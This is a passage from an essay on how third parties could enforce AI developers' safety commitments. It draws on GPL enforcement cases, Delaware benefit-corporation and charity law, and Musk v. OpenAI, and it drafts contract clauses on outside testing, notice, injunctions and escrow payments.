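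Employees know much more, but they depend on the developer for their salaries and often own its shares, which may lose value if it delays a product. Few people would sue their employer over a skipped test while still working there. Paragraph 13 therefore gives them a claim only over retaliation, which harms them personally and gives them a strong reason to sue.

The Verifier has the best evidence because it ran the tests, but it might hesitate to sue a company that pays it and could replace it. A developer would also reasonably distrust an examiner that could become its opponent in court, so the Verifier may be more useful as a witness than as a plaintiff.

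That leaves nonprofit organisations, which can have a purpose that matches the promise and no product to sell. Their weakness is a lack of money. Vizio can afford to wait much longer than a charity, and in December 2026 the Software Freedom Conservancy was asking donors for $468,014 to support its work. An organisation that enforces a safety contract needs a fund for lawyers and technical experts before a dispute begins. If the developer provides the money, it should pay the full amount at the start so that it cannot later threaten to stop paying. Naming two or three organisations in the contract guards against one of them closing, losing interest or becoming too friendly with the developer.

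### What developers would object to

Most commercial contracts contain a clause denying rights to anyone except the parties, and a developer's lawyers would want to keep it, mainly because they would worry about the number of possible claimants. DLA Piper warned that if any end user could enforce the GPL, companies' potential liability would increase dramatically, and a leading AI developer has far more users than Vizio has television buyers. Paragraph 14 and a short list of organisations entitled to sue would largely resolve this concern, especially if those organisations can ask only for compliance and their costs.

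A lawsuit would also let an opponent demand internal documents, including details of unreleased models and security weaknesses. Developers could reasonably ask for a private arbitrator and strict confidentiality. The public would then learn less about any breach, but the organisation could still get an order, which is the purpose of the clause.

Several organisations might also disagree. One could accept a developer's explanation while another sued over the same release, so the developer could not settle with confidence. The netfilter settlement suggests requiring a majority of the listed organisations to approve a lawsuit. This would reduce the risk from a rogue claimant, but a developer that wants to avoid enforcement would have fewer organisations to win over. For an urgent breach, such as the release of an untested model, the contract could let any one organisation ask for a temporary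 order and require a majority vote to continue.

The hardest objection to answer is that developers will promise less if strangers can sue them. VMware responded to years of pressure by removing Linux from its product, and an AI developer could respond by signing only vague promises or none. A customer who asked for paragraph 12 might have to accept weaker testing terms in return. That could still be a good trade, because a strict duty is unlikely to restrain the developer if only a satisfied customer can enforce it. But someone with enough bargaining power, such as an investor or a very large customer, has to insist on strangers' right to sue while the developer still needs their money.

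## Deciding who can sue inside a company, a charity or a trust

The parties to a contract can add a paragraph giving an outsider the right to sue. People who set up a company, a charity or a trust have less freedom, because the law already largely determines who may sue when those in charge neglect its purpose. In *Morice v Bishop of Durham* (1804), an English judge refused to uphold a gift for "benevolence and liberality", explaining that "There must be somebody, in whose favour the Court can decree performance". A mission to benefit humanity raises the same problem, because humanity cannot sue.

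### Stockholders of a public benefit corporation

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asks who gets to say no at Anthropic when commercial pressure conflicts with responsible development. In a Delaware court, only a stockholder with enough shares could. The directors of a public benefit corporation owe their balancing duty to the company and its stockholders, and section 367 of the Delaware Code limits which stockholders can enforce it. Plaintiffs must own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares on the day they sue. If the shares trade on a national exchange, a stake with a market value of $2 million is enough when that is less than 2%, as it is for any company worth more than $100 million.

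The threshold applies to every kind of lawsuit to enforce the balancing duty. The older text, Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019), mentioned only derivative suits, in which a stockholder sues on the company's behalf and the company receives any money recovered. By 2020, according to Practical Law's *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)*, the rule also covered stockholders suing in their own names.

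Anthropic's public offering greatly lowered the stake a stockholder needs to sue alone. *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first* (Garfinkle, 2026) reported a private valuation of $965 billion. A 2% stake was then worth about $19.3 billion, so only a few of the largest investors could have sued alone. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, 2026) gave the offer price as $83 a share, at which $2 million of stock comes to about 24,100 shares. At $166 a share, plaintiffs would need half as many.

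Four hundred people with $5,000 of stock each could now meet the threshold together. A safety charity could also meet it by investing savings in shares, which it would still own afterwards, although their value might fall. But section 367 keeps the other conditions for derivative suits, including section 327, which requires the plaintiff to have owned stock at the time of the conduct. A charity that read about a reckless release and bought shares the next day would generally be too late. Derivative plaintiffs must also ask the board to sue, or show why the directors could not consider the request fairly. Company charters and bylaws often add further conditions, such as a requirement to sue in the Court of Chancery.

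Section 367 counts shares or their market value, so votes do not help anyone reach the threshold. According to Anthropic's prospectus, neither the founders' special stock nor the trust's has any economic rights, so it is doubtful that either holding would qualify. The trust has little need to sue, since it can remove the directors it elected. Ordinary investors have fewer alternatives. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* notes the company's warning that they may find it difficult to replace directors.

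OpenAI's position is different because the OpenAI Foundation's stake has ordinary economic value and is far above the 2% threshold. The Foundation is therefore a rare stockholder with both a right to enforce the balancing duty and a mission that would justify doing so. But in practice a suit would be odd, because the Foundation appoints the company's directors and most of its own directors also sit on the company's board.

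### A duty that nobody has yet enforced

No court appears to have enforced the balancing duty against a company in a reported decision. Delaware introduced the public benefit corporation in 2013. The law firm Weil counts nearly two dozen Delaware companies of this kind that trade publicly or plan to, but describes case law on their directors' duties as scarce. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) names the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software developer Veeva as publicly traded examples, all much smaller than Anthropic.

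The stockholders who challenged MPower's refinancing met the 2% threshold but lost because Delaware law protects informed and disinterested directors. Under the *Revlon* decision of 1986, directors who sell control of an ordinary company must try to get the best price reasonably available, and stockholders can sue if they do not. Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties of PBC Directors* (2026) explains that the judge in the MPower case held that directors of a public benefit corporation do not have this duty. He suggested that a modified test, "PBC enhanced scrutiny", might replace it, but according to the law firm Reed Smith he did not work out what that test would involve.

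A careful board could benefit when stockholders lose the *Revlon* claim. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave ABC News the example of Musk's takeover of Twitter. Musk's offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties to stockholders by refusing it, even if they had thought him unfit to run the company. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed the public's interest and refused. But that freedom doesn't let users, or anyone else outside the company, sue directors who accept such an offer.

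Gadinis (2026) argues that Anthropic's trust shields most of the company's directors from market pressure, so they could tolerate a falling share price if they put the public first. That is a good reason to expect less stockholder pressure against safety, but it also means that stockholders who want *more* safety have little influence between lawsuits.

### Claims that avoid the threshold

Section 367 covers only actions to enforce the balancing duty, which leaves room for more specific claims. Under section 366, a public benefit corporation must give stockholders a statement at least every two years that sets out the board's objectives for promoting the public benefit, the standards it uses to measure progress, factual information about the results, and an assessment of them. On the statute's wording, a stockholder who sues because the company never sent the statement is not enforcing the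 balancing duty, and so should not need $2 million of stock.

The same reasoning could apply to a precise duty in the charter. Suppose a developer's charter required an outside certificate before each release, and the company released a model without one. A stockholder could argue that the directors broke a separate rule, however they had balanced competing interests. A judge would probably still require the stockholder to meet the usual conditions for a derivative suit, and might decide that the claim was really about the balancing duty. The charter should therefore state that the certificate requirement is separate from that duty.

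A stockholder can also ask to inspect company records for a proper purpose without meeting the 2% threshold. Since 2025 Delaware has limited this right mainly to formal documents, such as board minutes and materials given to directors. These documents might still show whether the board saw a safety report before a release, but would rarely show what engineers said to one another.

The right to sue does not change most stockholders' interest in the value of their shares. A pension fund with $2 million of Anthropic stock can sue over a neglected safety mission, but a successful suit might delay a product and reduce the value of the fund's shares. Stockholders' interests would match the mission more closely after a disaster had lowered the share price, but by then other people would have been harmed.

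### Who speaks for a charity

A charity has no stockholders. Its directors must use its property for a charitable purpose meant to benefit the public. In the United States, the state attorney general usually enforces this duty and can investigate a charity, sue its directors and ask a court to restore misused assets. The attorneys general of California and Delaware used this authority in 2025 to obtain commitments from OpenAI before its restructuring.

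Members of the public generally cannot sue over a breach of charitable trust on their own. California's Corporations Code allows suits by the charity, its officers and directors, the attorney general, and anyone with a contractual or property interest in the assets or a reversionary interest (a right to get them back if a stated event happens). The attorney general can also authorise a private person, called a relator, to sue in the public's name. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), California's Supreme Court allowed a minority of a college's trustees to sue the majority over a change in its purpose. A single director can therefore be a serious check on the board, provided the charity appoints people willing to dissent.

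Under the usual rule, a completed gift belongs to the charity, so a donor who dislikes how the charity spends it can complain to the attorney general but cannot sue. Donors who want more power have to reserve it when they make the gift. A gift agreement can restrict the money to a stated use, give the donor a right to sue, or send the unspent money to a second charity if the first breaks the terms.

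That last arrangement would suit a safety commitment. Suppose a foundation gives a nonprofit AI laboratory $50 million over five years, on terms that any unspent money goes to a children's hospital if the laboratory releases a model without an outside test. If the laboratory does this with $20 million unspent, the hospital stands to gain $20 million by suing. It needs to prove only that the laboratory released a model and had no test report, which doesn't require understanding AI. The hospital loses its incentive to sue once the laboratory has spent the money, so the foundation should pay in stages.

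### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk had reserved none of these rights when he gave money to OpenAI. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) puts his contributions in its early years at $38 million, while The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* gives about $44 million. In 2024 he sued, alleging that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had turned a charity into a business without his knowledge. He claimed breach of charitable trust, meaning that OpenAI had accepted his gifts for a charitable purpose and then abandoned it, and unjust enrichment, meaning that the defendants had kept benefits they had no right to. He also accused Microsoft of assisting the breach.

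Musk asked for more than $180 billion, the removal of Altman and Brockman from their posts, and a reversal of OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company, according to Capital Brief's *California jury sides with OpenAI, finds Musk claims filed too late*. Other outlets reported different sums.

The trial took place in Oakland in April and May 2026 and included three weeks of testimony. The Daily Journal reported that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and was selling the Picassos. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk's gifts were not specific enough to create a charitable trust. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, they also argued that the nonprofit's stake in the company, then worth about $200 billion, made it one of the best-funded nonprofits in the world. They told jurors that Musk had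 sued only after founding a competitor, xAI, in 2023.

The nine jurors did not decide between these accounts, because on 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, they unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their role was only advisory, since he was asking for the kind of relief that judges rather than juries traditionally grant. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted their finding the same day, saying "I've always said I would accept the jury's verdict", as WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports. Fortune (2026) reported that she dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment "as untimely".

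The American Bazaar lists the cut-off dates OpenAI relied on as 5 August 2021, 5 August 2022 and 14 November 2021, depending on the claim. If Musk knew or should have known of the alleged wrong before the relevant date, he had waited too long. The earliest date is exactly three years before he filed his federal suit on 5 August 2024. The November date applied to the claim against Microsoft, which he added later. Musk argued that time should run from when he later discovered what had happened, but no juror accepted this. OpenAI had publicly created its for-profit arm and accepted Microsoft's first billion dollars in 2019.

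Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult. Appeal courts seldom overturn findings of fact, and the date by which a claimant should have noticed a problem is largely a question of fact. According to the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, any appeal is likely to concern only a narrow legal point about timing. No ruling on an appeal had been reported by early December 2026, so no court had decided whether OpenAI breached a charitable trust, or whether Musk's gifts created one.

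The University of Western Australia article uses the case as evidence that it is hard to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's mission. Musk was unusually well placed to sue because he had helped found the organisation, could afford any lawyer, and had strong personal and commercial motives. Most donors to a safety charity would have given up much earlier.

### Changes that happen slowly

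Time limits on lawsuits have good justifications, since witnesses forget and companies need to rely on old decisions, but they make it harder to enforce commitments that erode in stages. When OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019, the nonprofit still controlled it and investors' returns were capped, so a donor who sued then would have been told that nothing important had changed. If the donor had waited until the 2025 restructuring, they could have been told that they were too late because the change had been obvious since 2019.

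Copyleft largely avoids this problem. American copyright claims also have a three-year limit, but it runs separately for each infringement. If Bolt started selling routers without source code ten years ago, Ana can still sue over the ones it sold last month.

A drafter can get a similar result for a safety contract by making the developer repeat its promise:

> (16) By 31 January each year the Developer will tell each organisation in Schedule B in writing whether the Developer complied with paragraphs 2 to 11 during the previous year, and will describe any failure. A missing or false statement is a new breach of this agreement.

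If the developer quietly stopped sending its monthly list of models to the Verifier in 2027 and an organisation found out in 2032, a claim over the first missing list might be out of time. But if the developer declared in January 2032 that it had complied throughout 2031, the organisation would have a new claim over that false statement. The annual statement also prompts each listed organisation to ask every year whether the developer has complied, which Musk had no routine occasion to do. The disadvantage is that a statement admitting a failure starts the limitation period, so an organisation that reads it and does nothing can lose its claim.

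### Who can hold trustees to their purpose

A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could sue the trustees, so courts traditionally upheld one only if its purpose was charitable, in which case the attorney general could act. A Delaware statute now recognises non-charitable purpose trusts and allows a person appointed in the trust document to enforce them. If the document appoints nobody, the Court of Chancery can appoint someone.

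Unlike the founders of a company under section 367, the founders of a purpose trust can appoint almost anybody as enforcer, including an organisation with no financial connection to the business. Anthropic's founders chose the company itself and groups of its stockholders. Morley and colleagues say that such a group must have held a sufficient percentage of the company's equity for a sufficient time, but their account does not give the figures. A minimum holding period would make it harder for a hostile investor to buy shares and immediately sue the trustees.

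The company and its stockholders, who can enforce the trust, could stop some abuses. If a trustee sold her vote or appointed directors to help a competitor, the company would have good reason to sue. But if the trustees approved whatever management wanted for ten years, the company would have no complaint and stockholders would probably be content, so neither is likely to sue trustees who do too little. A conscientious trustee could usually ask a court to correct her colleagues, as the trustees did in *Holt*, but this requires at least one such trustee. Stockholders can also amend the trust with a large enough majority, which a dissatisfied investor might find easier than a lawsuit.

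A founder who wanted to cover neglect as well could write this into the trust document:

> The organisations in Schedule B may enforce this trust. Any one of them may ask the court to order the trustees to do something this document requires, to correct a failure to act, or to remove a trustee who has a financial interest in the company. The company will pay their reasonable costs unless the court finds the claim frivolous.

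Trustees' claim to seat the directors they elect is much stronger than any claim about purpose. If Anthropic refused to seat a director the trust had elected, the trust could use section 225 of Delaware's company law, which lets any stockholder ask the Court of Chancery to decide who is validly a director. The judge would look at the charter and the vote and would not have to consider what benefits humanity. The court can therefore reliably protect the trust's power to choose directors, though not the quality of its choices.

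### Whether the public should have a claim

The people copyleft protects also have an uncertain right to sue, as the long dispute over Vizio's televisions has shown. But Ana has a clear claim, she shares Chen's interest in getting the source code, and nobody at Bolt appointed her. Public benefit corporation law gives the right to sue to investors, charity law gives it mainly to a public official, and Anthropic's trust gives it to the company and its investors. People whom an unsafe model might injure can sue under ordinary accident law once it has injured them, but they cannot sue to hold the developer to its mission.

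There are good reasons not to let everyone sue. A leading developer affects hundreds of millions of people, who want incompatible things. One group could sue because a model was released too early and another because it was released too late, each claiming to speak for humanity. Some plaintiffs would want a settlement payment more than a safer model, as McHardy's cases in Germany suggest. Rivals could use lawsuits to slow a competitor and read its internal documents, and the only person who has taken a case over OpenAI's mission to trial owns a rival AI company.

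Defenders of the current rule also argue that courts should defer to directors' business judgment. Judges don't know whether a model needs another month of testing, and if any disappointed member of the public could sue, directors might avoid difficult decisions or leave the board. A minimum shareholding ensures that plaintiffs have something to lose if a pointless lawsuit damages the company.

The last argument is weak for a company as large as Anthropic. At its earlier valuation of $965 billion, a $2 million stake was about 0.0002% of the company, so its holder would bear almost none of the cost of a bad lawsuit. The threshold mostly excludes people without money. It does not exclude people with bad motives or select for people who care about the mission.

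Delaware already addresses the more serious concern, about business judgment, by protecting directors' informed and disinterested decisions. In the MPower case the judge dismissed the claim before trial, even though the plaintiffs were substantial stockholders. If judges can reject weak claims that quickly, the law has less need to restrict who can bring them. A legislature could reasonably combine a demanding duty with a short list of plaintiffs, or a loose duty with a longer list. Delaware combines a loose duty with a short list, which protects directors twice against the same risk.

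A limited right for named organisations would meet most of the objections. Model legislation that many American states have followed for benefit corporations lets a company's charter name additional people who may bring such a case. Delaware's subchapter has no equivalent provision, but section 365(b) of the Delaware Code provides only that directors owe outsiders no duty "by virtue of" the company's public benefit provisions. A Delaware developer could therefore keep its corporate form and sign a separate contract with one or two independent organisations that promises specific conduct, such as outside testing. The organisations could sue the company for breaking that contract, and neither section 367 nor the protection for directors' balancing decisions would block the suit.

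## Getting a remedy in time

An organisation that sues a developer and wins may receive damages, an injunction, or specific performance, which is an order to keep the promise. English and American judges usually award damages and grant the other two only when money would not put things right. In the copyleft cases, the remedy depended heavily on whether the plaintiff claimed copyright infringement or breach of contract.

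### A dispute over model trains

Robert Jacobsen, a physics professor, led JMRI, a group of hobbyists who wrote free software for controlling model trains. They released it under the Artistic License, a free software licence looser than the GPL. In 2006 Jacobsen sued Matthew Katzer, whose company sold a competing program. The company admitted copying parts of JMRI's files. It had left out the authors' names, the copyright notices and a description of its changes, all of which the licence required.

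Jacobsen asked for a preliminary injunction, which lasts until trial. Judge Jeffrey White refused in August 2007. He read the licence as a broad permission with some promises attached, so Katzer had at most broken a contract. That reading decided the request, because judges in the western states then presumed irreparable harm, meaning harm that money cannot repair, for copyright infringement but not for breach of contract.

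In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit disagreed. Katzer had copied the files, so he had infringed unless the licence covered what he did. It allowed people to change and distribute the files "provided that" they met certain requirements, and California law usually treats those words as creating a condition. The licence also used the word "conditions" for these requirements. Anyone who ignored them was therefore acting without permission and infringing copyright. The judges added that an author may ask for compliance instead of a fee. They thought such terms might be meaningless if nobody could get an injunction, because the value of compliance is so hard to calculate. Both sides had accepted at the hearing that damages for breach of contract might be impossible to calculate.

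After the appeal judges sent the case back, Judge White again refused Jacobsen an injunction in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2009), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. By then the Supreme Court had ruled in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008) that a plaintiff must show that irreparable harm is likely, not merely possible. The appeal judges had listed harms that a free software author might suffer, such as losing reputation or improvements to the program, but Jacobsen had offered no evidence that he had suffered any of them. Katzer also said he had stopped using the files. The judge dismissed the contract claim too, partly because Jacobsen had not said what losses the breach had caused him, but allowed Jacobsen to rewrite the claim.

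In December 2009 Judge White accepted that a free program could support a claim for copyright damages, because there was evidence of what the contributors' work was worth, according to Proskauer's *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2009). The two sides settled two months later. Katzer accepted a permanent injunction and agreed to pay $100,000 over 18 months. JMRI's *Settlement Agreement* (2010) describes that sum as significantly less than the dispute had cost the group. The case has probably helped later licensors more than it helped Jacobsen, although Meeker's *Jacobsen v. Katzer Settled* (2010) notes that the injunction would have carried more weight as a precedent if he had won it in court.

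### An injunction in fifteen days

Harald Welte's 2004 case in Munich went much faster. On 18 March he warned the German subsidiary of Sitecom, a maker of networking equipment, that its router software included his firewall code but came without the GPL's text or the source code. Sitecom declined to sign a declaration promising to stop. It told the legal news site Out-Law that the declaration amounted to an admission of guilt with unlimited liability for costs. Welte applied for an injunction on 1 April, and the judges granted it the next day.

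Sitecom objected on 20 April, arguing that its parent company was responsible for the software. The judges upheld the order after a hearing in May. According to Munich District Court I's *Harald Welte vs. S... Deutschland GmbH* (2004), the judges did not think Welte should have to tolerate the violation until a full trial, and Sitecom had not shown serious harm to itself. The order let Sitecom keep distributing the code if it included the licence and made the source available.

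A safety organisation could not count on getting an order as quickly. Anyone could download the evidence against Sitecom from a website, and obeying the order cost the company little. A developer facing an order to postpone a new model would have much more to lose, so it would oppose the order more strongly.

### Putting a price on a free licence

Two companies that both sold their software and gave it away found it easier to claim money. Artifex offers Ghostscript, which interprets PDF files, either for a fee or free under a copyleft licence. The South Korean company Hancom sold office software containing Ghostscript from 2008 to 2016. It did not pay the fee or publish its own source code, although its website said it complied with the GPL.

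Artifex claimed both infringement and breach of contract in *Artifex Software, Inc. v. Hancom, Inc.* (2017). Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let both claims proceed. Artifex also wanted an order forcing Hancom to publish its source code. Corley did not rule this out so early in the case, but she called its chances "extremely dubious".

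Hancom then argued before the same U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that Artifex had lost nothing, since the licence was free. The judge said a jury could value the breach by the price of the paid licence or by Hancom's profits. Hancom also made an argument that matters for drafting safety contracts. The GPL ends a violator's rights automatically, so Hancom said that the contract had ended with its first breach in March 2008 and that it owed nothing for the eight years of sales that followed. The judge was not persuaded, because the wording suggested that Hancom had lost its rights but kept its duties. The companies settled in December 2017 on confidential terms (Klein, 2017, *Artifex and Hancom Reach Settlement Over Ghostscript Open Source Dispute*).

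Entr'Ouvert, a French cooperative owned by its 19 employees, had to wait much longer. It wrote LASSO, software that lets people log in once to use several websites, and offered it under GPL version 2 or for a fee. The telecoms company Orange built LASSO into a system it sold to the French state for a public services website. Entr'Ouvert sued in April 2011, days after using a French procedure that lets a copyright owner seize evidence of infringement.

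A court-appointed expert did not report until October 2017. Courts held in 2019, and again on appeal in 2021, that Entr'Ouvert could not sue for infringement because its complaint was really about a broken contract. France's highest civil court overturned that ruling in October 2022. It reasoned that a contract claim would deprive the owner of the power to seize evidence and would normally limit damages to what the parties could have foreseen.

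In *Entre'Ouvert vs ORANGE* (2024), the Cour d'appel de Paris finally found infringement, but the website had closed in July 2016, so nobody could order Orange to fix it. Entr'Ouvert had asked for €4 million. The court awarded €500,000 for lost revenue, €150,000 for Orange's profits and €150,000 for moral harm, plus €60,000 towards legal costs. The moral harm was largely that Orange had left Entr'Ouvert's name out of the code. To estimate the lost revenue, the court looked at prices that Entr'Ouvert had quoted to Orange, which ranged from €80,000 per processor to €3 million for the whole company. Entr'Ouvert had already won €150,000 in 2021 because Orange had exploited its work without paying.

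### Court time and model time

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, Opus 4.1 on 5 August and Opus 4.5 on 24 November. The gaps were 75 and 111 days, an average of 93. It has kept releasing models since, and its newest by November 2026 was Claude Mythos 5.2. The table shows how many releases would fit into each case at one every 93 days.

| Case | From | To | Time | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
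| Sitecom | Warning, March 2004 | First injunction, April 2004 | 15 days | None |
| Artifex | Letter to Hancom, June 2016 | Settlement, December 2017 | 18 months | About 6 |
| Jacobsen | Lawsuit, 2006 | Settlement, February 2010 | About 4 years | About 15 |
| Entr'Ouvert | Lawsuit, April 2011 | Judgment, February 2024 | Nearly 13 years | About 50 |

The case against Vizio, which has lasted more than five years without a verdict, would fall between the last two. A judgment that arrives after the developer has released six more models cannot undo what the first model did, but it can still punish the developer, and the prospect of it may make the developer more careful next time.

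Some of these delays had particular causes. Interoperable Europe's *Entre'Ouvert v/s Orange, or David v/s Goliath* (2024) attributes the length of that case to attempted mediation followed by several appeals, and the Jacobsen case included a separate fight over patents. Companies with a precise contract and good lawyers can move much faster. Twitter sued Elon Musk in Delaware on 12 July 2022 to make him complete his purchase of the company. The agreement expressly allowed Twitter to seek specific performance, the judge scheduled a trial for October, and Musk completed the purchase on 27 October, before the trial. The time from lawsuit to purchase was 107 days, about as long as Opus 4.1 was Anthropic's newest Opus model.

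### Why licensors softened their own penalty

Version 2 of the GPL ends a violator's permission automatically, with no grace period, so a single accidental breach can lead to a lawsuit without warning, as the GPL Cooperation Commitment points out. The Munich judges had thought the automatic loss "not particularly severe", because Sitecom could regain permission by accepting and following the terms. On a stricter reading, a violator needs forgiveness from every copyright holder, which is hardly practical for a program with thousands of them.

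Besides its 60-day rule for violators who stop, version 3 protects a company that corrects the problem within 30 days of its first notice from a copyright holder. Linux stayed under version 2, so in October 2017 some of its developers promised violators these newer terms as an extra permission covering their own code. In the kernel documentation's *Linux Kernel Enforcement Statement*, they wrote that they wanted "to deter unhelpful enforcement actions". Red Hat, Facebook, Google and IBM made a similar promise a month later for all their code under version 2, according to Red Hat's *Technology Industry Leaders Join Forces to Increase Predictability in Open Source Licensing*. By November 2018 more than 40 companies had joined, as *What you need to know about the GPL Cooperation Commitment* reports. They included VMware, which Christoph Hellwig had sued over Linux three years earlier.

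The automatic penalty had given the most power to people like Patrick McHardy, who profited from violations. The Software Freedom Law Center says fear of such lawsuits pressured manufacturers to stop using copyleft software. A licence cannot make companies share anything if they avoid the software it covers. The large companies also had their own reasons to prefer leniency, since they distribute a great deal of other people's GPL code.

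The Software Freedom Law Center says version 3 has not encouraged companies to violate the licence repeatedly, because only a first violation qualifies for the notice and grace period. Its evidence is limited, though, because most enforcement concerns version 2, as Red Hat's *Increasing Stability and Predictability in Open Source License Compliance* notes. Still, the first-time limit is a sensible answer to the behaviour that the Free Software Foundation complained of at Cisco, where each new product brought a new violation.

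A safety contract could copy this approach for mistakes the developer can correct, such as sending the Verifier a list a week late. It should not give a grace period for releasing an untested model, because if the developer publishes the weights, people will keep their copies whatever it does in the next 30 days.

### Damages for a broken safety promise

Damages depend on the claimant's own loss. A business customer may lose nothing when its supplier releases an untested model, and a charity listed in Schedule B has no sales to lose. If someone uses the model to attack a hospital's computers, the hospital suffers a serious loss but has no contract with the developer.

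Artifex and Entr'Ouvert could point to their own prices, but nobody sells permission to skip a safety test. A judge might instead base damages on what the developer would have paid to be released from its promise, or take away its profit from the breach. In *Attorney General v Blake* (2000), the British government recovered money that a publisher owed to a former intelligence officer, George Blake, for memoirs that broke his promise of secrecy. The judges reserved this remedy for exceptional cases. Even if a court applied it to an AI developer, the profit might only be what the company gained by releasing the model a few weeks early.

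### Orders to stop and orders to act

An injunction before release suits a safety promise much better, but the organisation has to know about the release in advance. It must then show that irreparable harm is likely, which Jacobsen failed to do even after winning his appeal. Showing this is even harder when the model is untested, because the missing test would have shown whether the model was dangerous.

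American judges also usually require security, a sum that covers the defendant's losses if the injunction turns out to be a mistake. If postponing a model costs the developer $10 million a day, security for a month could be $300 million, which few charities could provide.

The contract can reduce both problems. Delaware judges often accept a clause in which the parties agree in advance that a breach would cause irreparable harm. In *Martin Marietta Materials v. Vulcan Materials* (2012), the Court of Chancery relied partly on such a clause when it barred Martin Marietta for four months from pursuing a hostile takeover of Vulcan, whose confidential information it had misused. The decision came less than five months after the litigation began. Federal judges tend to give these clauses less weight, which is another reason to choose the court or arbitrator in the contract.

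Specific performance is more useful for the duties around a release. A judge can order a developer to send the monthly list of models or submit a model for testing, because it is clear what the developer must do. A judge would be very unlikely to order a company to develop AI responsibly, since nobody could tell when it had obeyed. After a release, an order to withdraw a model works if the developer runs it on its own servers. If the developer has published the weights, the order would only stop it from distributing more copies.

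### Consequences that need no court

The parties can also agree on consequences that follow automatically from a breach, so that the developer has to go to court if it objects. The simplest is a payment, which has to exceed what the developer gains from the breach. A developer that gains $10 million for each day it releases early would gain $450 million by skipping a 45-day test, so a single fee of $100 million would not deter it. A payment of $15 million for every day the model is available would remove the incentive.

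American courts will not enforce an agreed payment for breach if they consider it a penalty, meaning one far out of proportion to the loss the parties could expect. This is a problem when the person suing has lost almost nothing. English law is more flexible. In *Cavendish Square Holding v Makdessi* (2015), the UK Supreme Court asked whether the payment was out of all proportion to a legitimate interest in having the promise kept. A safety charity has such an interest, so the parties might choose English law. An American court might still refuse to enforce a payment that conflicted with its own state's public policy.

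Payment is faster if the developer hands over the money in advance. In escrow, a neutral agent holds the money and releases it when a stated event occurs. Escrow agents often refuse to pay while the parties disagree, so the contract should specify which documents trigger payment. Standby letters of credit work this way, and the bank must pay when it receives the required documents, without investigating the underlying dispute.

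A developer could also lose a licence that it needs, as a violator does under the GPL. The GPL ends a violator's licence automatically, but the copyright holder must still sue a company that carries on selling. It is also unclear whether a copyright licence can depend on safety testing. In *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010), a federal appeal court held that breaking a licence term is infringement only if the term is connected to one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as copying. Breaking an online game's rule against automated players was therefore not infringement. Breaking a rule that requires outside tests of any model trained on a programmer's code might not be infringement either, which would leave the programmer with a claim for breach of contract.

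Cutting off a developer's cloud computing would not depend on copyright, but it would interrupt service for millions of users, so a supplier might never dare to do it over one missed test. A threat to refuse computing power only for the untested model would be more credible.

For the testing contract, the drafter could combine advance notice, a quick order and a deposit:

> (17) The Verifier will send every report to the organisations in Schedule B on the day it sends it to the Developer. The Developer will give them 21 days' notice before deploying a model. (18) The Developer accepts that deploying a model in breach of paragraph 5 would cause harm that money cannot repair. A court or an emergency arbitrator may order the Developer not to deploy the model, or to withdraw it, without requiring proof of loss or security. (19) On signing, the Developer will deposit $300 million with the Escrow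 Agent. For each day on which a model is available in breach of paragraph 5, the Escrow Agent will pay $15 million to the fund in Schedule C, on receiving the Verifier's written statement that it has issued no favourable report. (20) If a list or statement under paragraph 8 or 16 is late or wrong, the Escrow Agent will pay the fund $1 million, unless the Developer corrects it within 30 days of being told. The Developer may use this grace period once. (21) A breach does not end the Developer's duties.

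Suppose the Verifier reports on 10 April that a tester obtained a working attack, and on 14 April the developer gives notice that it will release the model on 5 May. On 16 April, an organisation applies for an order. The International Chamber of Commerce's rules normally give an emergency arbitrator 15 days from receiving the file to decide, so a decision should come by about 1 May. If the developer instead releases the model on 5 May without giving notice, and the arbitrator makes it withdraw the model on 20 May, the fund receives $225 million for the 15 days. The fund must be independent of the Verifier and the organisations, so that nobody who reports a breach profits from it.

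If the developer ignored the arbitrator's order, a judge would have to confirm it, which would take time. The payments would continue in the meantime, but the deposit would run out after 20 days. The developer's lawyers would try to negotiate a smaller deposit, which would run out sooner. Paragraph 19 also gives the Verifier considerable power, since wrongly withholding a report could cost the developer $15 million a day. The developer could reasonably insist on a right to recover the money from the fund if an arbitrator later found that the Verifier had been wrong.

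## Preventing the commitment from being changed later

The payments and orders in the testing contract only work if the promise is still in force when the developer wants to break it, and a developer that can rewrite the promise first never has to breach it. Both copyleft projects and AI companies have loosened their terms, and in most cases whoever made the change could do so without asking the people the terms protected.

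### How one owner can relicense a program

Ana cannot withdraw the GPL from copies that people already have, but she can relicense her program, which means offering later versions under different terms. She loses some of that freedom once she accepts code from others. Suppose Esra sends her a fix under the GPL. Esra owns the copyright in the fix, and the GPL is Ana's only permission to distribute it. If Ana releases a closed version that includes the fix, she infringes Esra's copyright, just as Bolt infringed Ana's. To avoid this, she has to get Esra's consent or replace the fix with her own.

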